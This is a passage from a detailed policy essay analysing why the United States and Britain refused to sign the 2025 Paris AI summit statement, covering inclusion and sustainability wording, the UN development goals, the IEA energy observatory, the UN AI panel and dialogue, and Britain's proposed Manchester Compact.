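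Inclusion can mean programmes that take race and sex into account in hiring, training or contracts. The administration opposed such programmes, but the Paris statement does not promote them. The statement does promote inclusion in the sense of access to AI for poorer countries. None of the January orders is directed against that aim, and Kratsios showed some sympathy for it in a speech in India a year later. Nothing in the orders suggests hostility to the other senses of inclusion, which are a wide choice of AI suppliers and AI in many languages.

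In the French translation, "gender equality" means equal treatment of women and men. The Trump administration said it was in favour of that, and Trump presented his order on sex and gender as a defence of women's rights. If the English term means the same, the two sides disagreed over the word "gender" but not over the aim.

The argument is strongest if "inclusive" AI means AI that developers have adjusted to represent different groups. The US administration opposed such adjustments, as Vance's remarks in Paris on bias had already made clear. Even on that reading, the second premise is doubtful, because the statement does not ask developers to adjust anything. At most, someone could later have cited a signature endorsing "inclusive" AI to support such adjustments.

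The apparent conflict over substance comes mostly from confusing two meanings of a word. This does not establish why the United States refused to sign, because governments also care about the wording of what they sign.

### Refusing a vocabulary

A defender of the DEI explanation can accept all of this and still argue that the administration objected to the statement's title and vocabulary rather than its content. Signing a statement means endorsing both, and most people will only see the title. The administration had just made opposition to DEI one of its first acts, so a headline saying the vice president had signed up to "inclusive" AI would have looked like a retreat, whatever the statement's third paragraph said about digital divides.

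The less a document requires of its signatories, the more a signature serves only as a signal. A government that dislikes the signal has no particular reason to sign if the text offers it nothing else, even if the statement is harmless.

American officials behaved this way in other cases around the same time. On 5 February, six days before the Paris statement came out, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would skip a G20 meeting in Johannesburg. Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Snubs G-20 Meeting Citing South Africa’s Focus on Equality* (2025) quotes his complaint that South Africa was using the G20 to promote "solidarity, equality, & sustainability", which he called "DEI and climate change". But the South African agenda had little to do with DEI in the sense of the January order. According to Good Authority, a website where political scientists comment on current affairs, it targeted economic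 inequality between G20 members, for example through a commission on the high cost of borrowing for African countries.

Rubio therefore used "DEI" to refer to the kind of inequality that the Paris statement is mainly about. This is the best evidence that the difference between the two meanings, though clear in principle, did not matter much to those in charge of American diplomacy. Rubio also had other complaints about South Africa, including the expropriation of private property, so he might have stayed away anyway.

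A UN vote on 4 March is an even closer parallel, because it concerned a text. The General Assembly adopted a resolution creating an International Day of Hope by 161 votes to 1, with four abstentions; the United States cast the only vote against. The US delegate objected to "references to diversity, equity and inclusion that conflict with US policies" in the text, according to the United Nations' *Education for Democracy, Agreement on Conservation of Marine Biological Diversity*. He also thought countries should spend their money and effort on more serious matters than international days.

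The UN's summary does not specify which references he meant. A likely candidate is the call for a "more inclusive, equitable and balanced approach to economic growth", which Crooks and Liars' *U.S. Only Country At UN To Vote Against International Day Of Hope* (2025) quotes from the resolution. If so, the United States rejected the resolution partly because it called for more inclusive economic growth, which, like access to AI, has little to do with federal hiring.

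Six days later, American diplomats declined to support a political declaration on women's rights at the UN, though they had joined the negotiations and welcomed its focus on the rights of women and girls. In the U.S. Mission to the UN's *Explanation of Position on the Commission on the Status of Women* (2025), they regretted that it lacked "precise terminology" recognising women as biologically female. They gave several other reasons, such as its support for the UN's development goals, so the terminology alone may not have been decisive. They withheld support even though, as they pointed out, the declaration was non-binding and changed no law.

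The same document shows that the United States could be flexible. It preferred "equal pay for equal work" to "equal pay for work of equal value", but accepted the latter on the understanding that it meant pay equality between men and women. It could have treated "inclusive" the same way in Paris, by signing and announcing that it took the word to mean wide access to AI. "Gender equality" would have been easy to fix. In a 2025 statement to a UN committee, the United States asked for terms that clearly refer to "women and men, girls and boys". The French translation of the Paris statement already has such a term, which the drafters could have translated back into English.

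These examples make the DEI explanation more plausible than the orders alone do. They show that the administration sometimes rejected texts partly over this vocabulary, including economic ones, but not that it did so in Paris. Two of the three also date from after the summit. If the explanation is right, the administration should also have rejected other texts with the same words, which can be checked.

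A commentator in Worldcrunch agreed that the wording did not suit the US administration, but thought the real problem was the worldview behind it, especially on regulation. Both explanations could be true, since governments often object to a word because they dislike the policy they associate with it. If so, replacing "inclusive" with "accessible" would have removed one objection without persuading the United States to sign.

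### Whether Britain objected

Nothing indicates that the British government objected to this language. Neither of its two stated complaints concerns it, and no minister has criticised the words "inclusive", "diversity" or "gender equality". Britain had also co-chaired the Seoul summit, which had inclusivity on its agenda.

The government source in PYMNTS said Britain could not get some of the statement's language changed, and the only open question is which language. It could have been any phrase, but passages on governance or security fit much better with what ministers told Parliament.

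Outside observers did not attribute the British refusal to DEI either. Tennison found it unclear whether Britain objected to any particular part of the statement or was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". Tasioulas and colleagues attributed the refusal to alignment with the United States and a preference for lighter regulation than the EU's. If they are right about the alignment, American dislike of the word "inclusive" could have influenced the British decision even though nobody in the British government objected to it.

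## Sustainability, energy and the UN development goals

The other adjective in the statement's title, "sustainable", is more likely than "inclusive" to have troubled Washington. Three weeks before the summit, Trump had ordered the United States to withdraw from the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Rubio had also named "sustainability" in his complaint about the G20. But the word has several meanings, and only some relate to American climate policy.

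### Seven uses of one word

The word "sustainable" appears seven times, including once in the title, in the English text from the Prime Minister of Canada. One use is purely economic and refers to lasting growth, in the statement that AI at work should bring "opportunity for sustainable growth". Two others come from UN development policy. The signatories want faster progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), and they later list "sustainable development" among the topics for a global reflection on AI. The goals start with poverty and hunger, and also cover health, schooling, work and action on climate change.

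The environmental meaning of "sustainable" is clearest in the passage on energy, where the signatories want more investment in "sustainable AI systems" and specify in brackets that these include hardware, infrastructure and models. The priority of making AI "sustainable for people and the planet" is broader. "Planet" must refer to the environment, but "sustainable for people" could mean almost anything that is good for society. The title uses the same words, and the last line of the statement repeats "sustainable" without explaining it.

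The statement contains very little about the environment, although its title mentions the planet. The words "climate", "emissions" and "carbon" do not appear, and "environment" appears once, in a mention of an international discussion. The statement includes no target for energy use, no request that companies disclose how much power they use, and no preference for one source of electricity over another.

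More than 100 civil society groups had asked for much more before the summit. Homo Digitalis' *We sign a common CSO statement for the AI Summit* lists their demands. The governments did not adopt the first two, which were to phase out fossil fuels and to keep computing "within limits".

### The Paris Pact for People and the Planet

The statement comes closest to a climate commitment in its first paragraph, though only indirectly. The participants say they chose their priorities in line with the Paris Pact for People and the Planet, and with the principle that countries must have "ownership of their transition strategies".

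The Paris Pact for People and the Planet is mainly about development finance. Its *4P Progress Report* (2024) traces the pact to a summit on global financing that Macron hosted in June 2023. The pact is meant to reform the international financial system so that poorer countries can raise more money for the SDGs, for which the annual shortfall had reached 4.2 trillion dollars. Groups of countries and institutions work on particular issues, such as green bonds, international taxes, and loan contracts that suspend repayments after a natural disaster.

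The founders gave the pact four principles. Three are that no country should have to choose between fighting poverty and saving the planet, that vulnerable economies need more money, and that the financial system should become more efficient and draw on private capital. The other is that every country adopts its own strategy, according to its needs and constraints, for reaching "the Paris agreement target". The AI statement's phrase about transition strategies comes from this principle.

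The AI statement keeps each country's ownership of its strategy but leaves out the target. Without the target, the principle comes close to a promise that nobody will tell a country how to run its energy policy. No press account of the American objections mentions the pact, so we can only guess how Trump's officials saw the reference to it. They might have liked the principle, but they might also have disliked the reference on sight, because "Paris", "pact" and "planet" together sound like the climate agreement that the president had just left. Anyone who looked up the pact would also have found the target that the statement omits.

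Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom is among the 52 countries that the progress report lists as supporters of the pact in April 2024. This is weak evidence about why they refused to sign in Paris, because a government clearly did not need to belong to the pact to sign a statement that mentions it. Only 21 of the 58 states that signed the AI statement are on the list, although others may have joined the pact in the ten months between. China, Japan, Canada and Italy are missing, and so is France, perhaps because it counted itself as the host.

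Britain worked with the pact in any case, and has continued to do so. The progress report credits Britain with leading the call for disaster clauses in loan contracts, which the United States under President Biden had also joined, and with co-chairing a French-British project on biodiversity credits. The UK government's *Global Partnerships Compact*, connected with a development conference in London in May 2026, includes a page of commitments from the pact, which over 70 countries had joined by then.

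### The energy passage and the observatory

The statement's passage on energy says that a discussion at the summit "has led to" four results: sharing knowledge to encourage investment, promoting further international discussion, welcoming an observatory, and showcasing "energy-friendly AI innovation". The observatory was the only one whose existence people could later check.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy data and advises governments, was to run the observatory. According to the French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025), the observatory was meant to help predict how much energy data centres and AI models will need, use AI to improve energy systems and cut carbon emissions, and promote AI-based inventions in the energy sector.

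Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, discussed energy in Paris mostly as a problem of supply. He warned that many planned data centres could be delayed or cancelled unless governments and companies worked together on power infrastructure, according to Climate Action. He also announced that the observatory would open on 10 April 2025.

The observatory opened in June, two months late; in April the IEA had instead published a long report called *Energy and AI*, according to the agency's summary of its activities. The observatory is a public website with data on the electricity consumption of data centres by region. It started with 20 case studies of AI in the energy sector, which the IEA described at the launch. Schools in Stockholm, for instance, use AI to save energy on heating and ventilation, and steel and cement plants in Czechia, Spain and the United States use it to burn gas more efficiently.

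The International Energy Agency (IEA) planned to add more detailed data and, in 2026, to survey how energy companies are using AI. In a separate report, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, it found that electricity demand from data centres rose by 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand worldwide rose by 3%. The agency also found that each AI task needed less and less power, but more people were using AI and energy-intensive uses such as AI agents were spreading.

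In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It expects their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by then (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

So the signatories got the shared knowledge they had asked for, but the statement does not oblige any government to act on the figures.

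### American policy on climate and energy

On 20 January 2025, his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14162, "Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements". In it, he told the US ambassador to the UN to give notice of withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and ended American commitments to pay for climate measures abroad. He also told the departments that handle international energy agreements to give priority to economic efficiency, American prosperity, consumer choice and fiscal restraint.

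The withdrawal took effect a year later and made the United States the only country to have left the agreement (ESG Today, *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*). The administration has since moved further away from international climate policy. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that it stayed away from the annual UN climate summit in November 2026 for the second year in a row, and quotes Trump calling global warming the "greatest con job" in history.

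The United States could have signed the Paris AI statement without violating the January order. The order covers a climate treaty, related funding, and agreements that could burden the American economy. The statement contains no climate obligation or request for money. But a government that had just left one international environmental commitment may not have wanted to sign another, even a symbolic one.

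On the same day, Trump declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156. He argued that the country produced too little energy and needed reliable power to stay ahead in technology. The order's definition of energy covers oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower, among others, but leaves out wind and solar. In another order, "Unleashing American Energy", he set out to increase production on federal land and in federal waters.

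These orders do not conflict much with the energy passage. Trump and the signatories both recognised that AI needs a lot of electricity. They would disagree if "sustainable AI systems" had to run on wind and solar power, but the statement does not require this. Trump's officials also had no obvious reason to object to better data on how much power data centres need, since they wanted to supply that power.

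The United States and Britain also remained involved in this work after refusing to sign. Both are members of the IEA, as Spencer and Singh's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* confirms. In June 2025 the G7 leaders asked for a joint plan on AI and energy, which the agency has helped to prepare.

US relations with the IEA have since become more difficult. In September 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the United States might leave the agency if the two sides could not agree on climate issues, according to Offshore Engineer's *US Threatens to Leave IEA Unless Agency Reforms on Climate Issues* (2026). That dispute could make an observatory run by the IEA look more objectionable now than it did in February 2025, but it is not evidence that the Americans objected to it then.

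### The American rejection of the development goals

The clearest US statement against any of the language of sustainability came on 4 March 2025, three weeks after the summit. The UN General Assembly was voting on a resolution for an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, which also reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the SDGs. The US representative, Edward Heartney, told the assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the agenda and the goals (Besheer, 2025, *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*). He added that the United States would no longer reaffirm them "as a matter of course".

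Heartney complained that the goals advance "soft global governance" that is inconsistent with American sovereignty, as quoted in a message on a mailing list of ICANN, the organisation that manages internet domain names. He also argued that voters had rejected "globalist endeavors" of this kind. Spotlight Nepal's *US Rejects UN 2030 Agenda And SDGs* (2025) reports a third objection, that "gender and climate ideology" pervade the goals.

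The assembly adopted the resolution by 162 votes to 3, with only Argentina and Israel joining the United States in voting against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting*.

The complaint about soft governance matters most for the Paris statement, because it explains how a non-binding text could still do harm. The SDGs are not legally binding either, and Heartney accepted that the agenda used neutral language. He still considered them harmful because they advanced a programme of governance that Americans had not voted for. Someone who shares this view has a reason to refuse a text like the Paris statement even if every sentence in it is mild.

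The administration has since applied the policy widely. Later in 2025, the United States' *Explanation of vote* to the UN's disarmament committee rejected "all references to SDGs". It dissociated the country from passages in 16 draft resolutions because of wording on the SDGs, gender or the Pact for the Future, a 2024 UN agreement. Disarmament has even less to do with the goals than AI does, so the Americans were clearly objecting to the reference itself.

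It is less clear that rejecting the SDGs was already American policy in February. Lafortune and Sachs, two leaders of a UN-backed network that promotes the goals, date the change to March 2025. They call the earlier American attitude "silent neglect". The United States had never presented a voluntary review of its progress on the goals, although 190 of the 193 UN members had. Officials may have decided on the change weeks before Heartney announced it, and Rubio's complaint about "sustainability" suggests they were already thinking along these lines. But no published document from before the summit rejects the SDGs.

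Of the three passages, the SDG reference conflicts most directly with American policy as a whole. The participants in Paris presented their work as a way of "accelerating progress" towards the goals. The United States could not easily have signed that in February and then denounced the goals in March. The "planet" wording clashes with the administration's attitude to climate policy but not with any particular rule. The energy passage hardly conflicts with American policy.

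If only positions on record by 11 February count, the "planet" wording comes first instead, because Trump had already ordered the withdrawal from the climate agreement and Rubio had equated "sustainability" with climate change.

The press reports fit this second ranking somewhat better. They mention American objections to sustainability, the environment and the UN, but none mentions the SDGs. The reporters' sources may have meant the SDGs when they spoke of the UN, or the Americans may have read the first paragraph less closely than their colleagues in New York would have a month later.

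### Britain and the Coalition for Sustainable AI

Sustainability is an unlikely reason for Britain's refusal to sign the statement. On 11 February, the day the statement came out, France launched a Coalition for Sustainable AI with the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies. The French ministry's announcement lists Britain among the ten governments that supported the coalition. The US government is not on the list, although several American companies, including Nvidia, AMD and IBM, are founding members.

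Climate Action mentioned British support on 13 February, eight days before the ministry updated its announcement and could in theory have added Britain. The Norwegian government's *Norway joins international coalition for sustainable AI* also names the United Kingdom as a participant. The coalition is almost certainly the sustainability agreement that the British government mentioned to the BBC on the day of the refusal.

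A government that supports the Coalition for Sustainable AI makes no binding or financial commitment, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Data center operators suppliers and chip designers form coalition for sustainable AI*. The coalition's website lists its main activities as finding AI projects that help the environment, so that others can learn from them, and developing better ways to measure, report and reduce the environmental impact of AI.

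The aims of the Coalition for Sustainable AI are more openly environmental than anything in the Paris statement. According to a presentation by the coalition, its founders want to bring AI development into line with "global sustainability goals" and support the "ecological transition". *Paris Summit Launches Coalition for Sustainable AI*, an article from the sustainable development think tank IISD, takes those goals to be the UN Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs).

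A government that objected to the word "sustainable", to the development goals or to attention to AI's energy use would be unlikely to have supported this coalition. Signing the statement would have required about as little of Britain as supporting the coalition did, so the low burden cannot explain why it supported the coalition but refused to sign. British support may still have been a consolation for the French hosts.

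Flagg, of the trade association UKAI, was the main British commentator to connect the refusal with energy. He worried about the industry's growing need for power and welcomed the refusal as a hint about future policy, but he did not claim to know the reason for it.

Concern about energy would be a strange reason for the British government to reject the statement, which sets no limit on the power AI companies may use. The statement also welcomes an observatory that studies how to get enough electricity to data centres, which is what Flagg's members want. The coalition is more relevant to his worry because its participants want to reduce AI's environmental impact, yet the British government chose to support it.

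## International governance and the role of the UN

The best-documented complaints from both governments are about international governance. An official at the talks told the Financial Times that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off, and Downing Street wanted more "practical clarity on global governance". The statement has only a few lines on the subject, but they vary a lot in strength, and a government could easily accept some and reject others.

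In the Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the statement, the third paragraph lists existing initiatives by the UN, UNESCO (for its recommendation on the ethics of AI), the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. The participants only "acknowledge" these initiatives. The statement uses "multilateral" once, as the label for this list, and "multi-stakeholder" three times. If the official meant the word "multilateral" itself, the United States objected to the label for a list of eight organisations and groups, five of which it belonged to.

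The participants also make it a priority to reinforce international cooperation to "promote coordination in international governance", but the text names no coordinator. Coordinating the rules that countries and organisations already have is a much weaker aim than writing common rules.

The firmest wording is the commitment in the fourth paragraph to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI at the UN.

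### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

Both bodies come from a paragraph of the Global Digital Compact that appears in ITU's *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*. In it, governments commit to setting up an independent panel "within the United Nations", with experts from all regions, to assess AI's impacts, risks and opportunities, and to starting a dialogue on AI governance between governments and other interested groups. The paragraph gives neither body any power over governments or companies, and it leaves almost all practical details open, such as the panel's size and how often the dialogue would meet.

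Diplomats in New York were just beginning to fill these gaps when the Paris summit took place. According to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, member states held a first informal consultation on 17 January 2025 and a second on 19 February, eight days after the statement came out. The first full draft followed in March. A government that signed in Paris was therefore promising to help start two bodies whose design was not yet settled. This is a modest argument for caution, and it applies equally to an American who feared a strong UN body and a Briton who wanted the details.

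The General Assembly settled those details on 26 August 2025. Under its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and can add shorter thematic briefs.

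The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes it as a discussion forum whose main product is a summary by the two co-chairs. It will come closest to a negotiation in 2027, when the co-chairs are supposed to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, at which the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

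Neither body can write rules, inspect companies or order a government to do anything, and both deal only with non-military AI. The Assembly gave them no new money. It asked the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and encouraged governments and private donors to contribute.

### How much the statement favours the UN

Hersey had reported that the drafters gave the UN more prominence and the OECD less in the weeks before the summit. The final text favours the UN on governance. UN initiatives come first in the list of existing work, and the only governance bodies the signatories promise to start are UN ones. The signatories also look forward to a UNESCO forum on ethics and to the AI for Good summit, which the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU) organises. But the statement's practical projects are mostly outside the UN. Individual countries founded the Public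 Interest AI Platform. The International Energy Agency, which is not a UN body, runs the energy observatory.

The text does not place the UN above the other organisations. The sentence about the panel and the dialogue ends with a promise to align existing efforts, "ensuring complementarity and avoiding duplication". This most likely means that the UN should not redo what the OECD or the G7 already does. Efforts can only complement each other if several organisations stay active, and under the Global Digital Compact itself, the panel is expected to draw on existing national, regional and international work. Because the sentence starts with the compact, it could also be read as asking the other organisations to follow the UN. The Élysée's French translation makes that reading slightly easier by translating "align" as *harmoniser*.

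American officials have also objected to duplication. On the day the Assembly settled the details of the panel, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on UN cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The American representative complained that the work duplicated the UN's own, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. If it had signed the Paris statement, the United States could have used the promise on duplication in the same way against any UN office trying to expand its role in AI.

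*Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by Singh and Verdier, was more ambitious than the statement that leaders were asked to sign. Singh and Verdier were the Indian and French co-chairs of a summit working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. They wanted a "strong, inclusive global governance framework", although they admitted that the group had not properly debated whether AI needs its own governance system. They also stressed that governance could consist of codes of conduct, open standards or the sharing of good practice, and did not have to mean regulation. An American objection to global governance would fit their text better than the leaders' statement.

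### "International frameworks" in English and French

According to The Times, the language that the United States supposedly wanted to remove included the words "taking into account international frameworks", from the statement's second priority, on open, inclusive and trustworthy AI. The English wording is mild, because a government can take a framework into account and then decide to do something else. The statement does not define "frameworks", but the word most likely refers to the initiatives listed just before. These range from UNESCO's voluntary recommendation to the work of the EU, which has a binding law on AI.

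The French version is stronger because *dans le respect des cadres internationaux* means "in compliance with international frameworks", so considering a framework and then ignoring it would not be enough. The statement also refers to frameworks twice in its first paragraph.

| Subject | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Open AI models | "in compliance with countries frameworks" | *respectant les cadres nationaux* |
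| Policy standards | "in line with international frameworks" | *dans le respect des cadres internationaux* |
| The second priority | "taking into account international frameworks for all" | *dans le respect des cadres internationaux* |

The English text uses "in compliance with" only for each country's own rules and weaker expressions for international ones. The stronger wording for national rules ought to have suited a government worried about its sovereignty. The French translation loses this distinction because the translator used a form of *respect* every time.

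In English, "for all" could describe either the frameworks or the people to whom AI should be open. The translator seems to have chosen the people, since the French version has *ouverte à tous* at the start of the priority and no equivalent of "for all" at the end.

The negotiators probably argued over the English wording, because the Council of the European Union gives English as the original language of its copy. The English wording is a promise to take international frameworks into account, while the French wording means complying with them. But people can also read the stronger meaning into the English. Tasioulas and colleagues describe the statement as a call for AI to "adhere to international frameworks", and suggest that some might see a conflict with the American model of free speech. That conflict is hard to find in the English wording, but an American lawyer could still have worried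 that other governments would later cite it as if it meant compliance.

### American policy towards UN bodies

On 4 February 2025, a week before the statement came out, Trump signed *Executive Order 14199* (Federal Register, 2025), which ended American participation in the UN Human Rights Council and funding for UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. He also gave the Secretary of State 90 days to review American membership of UNESCO. The order also required a review, within 180 days, of every treaty the United States had joined and every intergovernmental organisation it belonged to and supported.

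In the order, Trump complained that some UN bodies were hostile to Israel and had drifted from the UN's original mission of preventing war. The order does not mention AI or object to international cooperation in general, but it is the best documentary support for the reported American objection. The Paris statement refers to UNESCO twice, citing its recommendation and its forum. To sign, American officials would have had to approve both references a week after the president questioned whether the country should stay in UNESCO, and they may have preferred to wait. But they could have signed without prejudging the review, since acknowledging a recommendation does not commit a country to remaining a member.

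The United States announced on 22 July 2025 that it would leave UNESCO. In the State Department's announcement, *The United States Withdraws From The United Nations Educational, Scientific And Cultural*, Bruce (2025) criticised the agency's "outsized focus" on the Sustainable Development Goals and its admission of Palestine. Smithsonian magazine's *The U.S. Is Withdrawing From UNESCO for the Third Time* reports that officials planned to complete the withdrawal by the end of 2026. UNESCO is one of the four offices that jointly run the secretariat of the global dialogue on AI, according to Global Partners Digital.

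In January 2026, after the broader review, Trump ordered the government to leave 66 other bodies, 31 of them part of the UN. The White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) does not list the OECD or the ITU, both of which work on AI. It does not list the AI panel or the dialogue either, but this means little because countries do not join the panel as members.

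The list includes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which, much like the UN's AI panel, assesses research and makes no rules. The administration was therefore willing to reject an international body with no regulatory power. This weakens the argument that the two AI bodies are too weak to have given Washington a reason to object to the UN passages in the Paris statement.

### American conduct towards the panel and the dialogue

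In August 2025 the United States let the panel and the dialogue go ahead. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution creating them without a vote, although the American representative demanded a vote the same morning on a separate text about the Commonwealth of Independent States. The AI resolution contains much of what the United States supposedly disliked in Paris. Under the resolution, the dialogue should hold "open, transparent and inclusive discussions", help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, and cover open AI models.

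The United States let the resolution pass in August without demanding a vote, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a commitment to these two bodies had been an absolute obstacle in February. This does not show that it supported the resolution, since diplomats do not demand a vote on every text they dislike.

The United States soon took a much harder tone. On 24 September, Kratsios told a Security Council debate on AI that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) transcribes the debate. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that the Americans wanted countries to keep control of their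 own AI policies. The United States told the UN's disarmament committee in 2025 that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive" and that rejecting them was the president's "clearly stated policy".

The United States demanded a vote when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* quotes the American representative as calling the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition.

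The panel cannot regulate anything, so she was probably more worried about what the UN might do later. Few governments shared her concern. Australia, Canada and South Korea joined a European statement that welcomed the panel, and so did Israel, even though it had not signed the Paris statement either.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part, but CADE's figure implies that about 30 of them did not attend. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the narrower claim that the dialogue gave every country a seat, as quoted in ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with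 urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The co-chairs' summary covers digital divides, technical capacity and human rights, which the Paris signatories also put near the top of their text.

This history makes the official's account in the Financial Times more credible, because opposition to international governance of AI became firm American policy, which officials repeated in several places. It does not prove that the policy existed in February 2025. The order of 4 February shows that the White House distrusted some UN bodies, but the explicit rejections of global AI governance date from September onwards. In Paris, Vance still asked for international regulatory regimes, provided they helped the industry.

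Kratsios rejected centralised control, which the signatories in Paris had not proposed. Their statement conflicts with his position only if one expects coordination and dialogue to become control over time. That worry is close to Heartney's complaint about "soft global governance".

### The British complaint about clarity

One way to test Downing Street's complaint is to check whether the statement says who should do what, and by when.

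| Undertaking on governance | Who acts | Concrete result | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote coordination in international governance | Not specified | None | None |
| Hold a "global reflection" on safety, human rights and other topics | Not specified | None | None |
| Take note of discussions in other forums | Participants | None | None |
| Start the UN panel and dialogue | Participants, through the UN | Two new bodies | None |
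| Align existing efforts | Participants | Less duplication | None |

The British were right by this test. Only the UN bodies would produce anything that people could later check, and the statement does not explain how these bodies would relate to the OECD or the G7. It also does not say who would decide whether two efforts overlap, or which should take precedence if they do.

The summit's preparations had not settled these questions. Singh and Verdier called their group's discussions on making different standards and policies compatible "inconclusive". During its seven months of work, the group also compiled a review of what international organisations were doing about AI, which is probably the "mapping" that the EU's copy of the statement mentions. But its rapporteurs decided not to publish the review because they could not verify what the organisations had told them.

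It is less clear whether this was a good reason to refuse. Diplomats were going to settle the details of the panel and the dialogue at the UN, where Britain could take part whether or not it signed in Paris. The French hosts would have struggled to provide those details before the UN had drafted anything.

Still, British diplomats made a similar request a year later. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, the British representative urged its members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. He presented this as a condition for trust in the panel and did not question whether the UN should have one. His request supports the explanation the government gave in February 2025 better than anything ministers told Parliament, because he was raising the same concern in a different setting and did not have to defend a refusal to sign.

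A more detailed statement would probably not have satisfied the United States. The August resolution settled many of the practical questions about the panel and the dialogue, and specified that the panel's reports must be non-prescriptive. Afterwards Britain gave advice on how the panel should work, while the United States voted against the appointment of its members. A clearer Paris text might likewise have won Britain over, but the United States objected to the UN having any role. To meet that objection, the drafters would have had to cut the passages that Britain wanted them to explain.

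### From Paris to the Manchester Compact

In early 2025, British policy on global AI governance relied mainly on the summits Britain had started and on its AI Security Institute. The government wanted international cooperation. In its written answers about its refusal to sign, it did not object to a role for the UN, nor did it say which organisation it wanted in charge or what a clearer text would look like.

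By the spring of 2026, British ministers were talking more about the speed of AI progress and who controlled it. In the speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, the technology secretary, Kendall, warned that five companies controlled 70 per cent of the world's computing power for AI, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. Britain had declined to sign the Paris statement, but it had now moved closer to the text on this point, since the signatories had also wanted to avoid "market concentration".

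Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, has gone much further. In September 2026 he promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to broker a global agreement on AI, as reported by Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On 30 November he gave the agreement a name, the "Manchester Compact", after the city where G20 leaders will meet on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for it:

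- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham presented the guardrails to a parliamentary committee, according to Byrne's transcript of the session, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). He read out a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, with much uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

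The proposal does better than the Paris statement on "practical clarity". It assigns specific tasks to developers and independent experts, and the Manchester summit gives leaders a date by which they could agree. The AI Security Institute is also due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. But the announcement does not define an incident or specify who would choose the experts and what would happen to a developer that turned them away. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, so it is too early to judge them as a finished text.

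Britain has also chosen a different forum, the G20, which is far smaller than the UN but includes both the United States and China. The government's announcement does not mention the UN's panel or dialogue. Burnham also seems to be choosing his words with Washington in mind. He told the committee that "guardrails" was President Trump's phrase, and that using it meant "we are all talking the same language".

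The choice of word may not be enough to win US agreement. Burnham wants outside experts to check AI developers, many of them American, under an agreement between governments. Kratsios rejected global governance of AI in general terms, and his reported remarks make no exception for the G20.

The Manchester Compact is only weak evidence of why Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, since it came nearly 22 months later, under a different prime minister and after rapid progress in AI. But it fits Downing Street's complaint about clarity better than the anonymous complaint that the Paris wording was "too restrictive". Britain now wants developers to report incidents and accept independent checks, and the Paris statement required neither.

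## Openness, trust and information integrity

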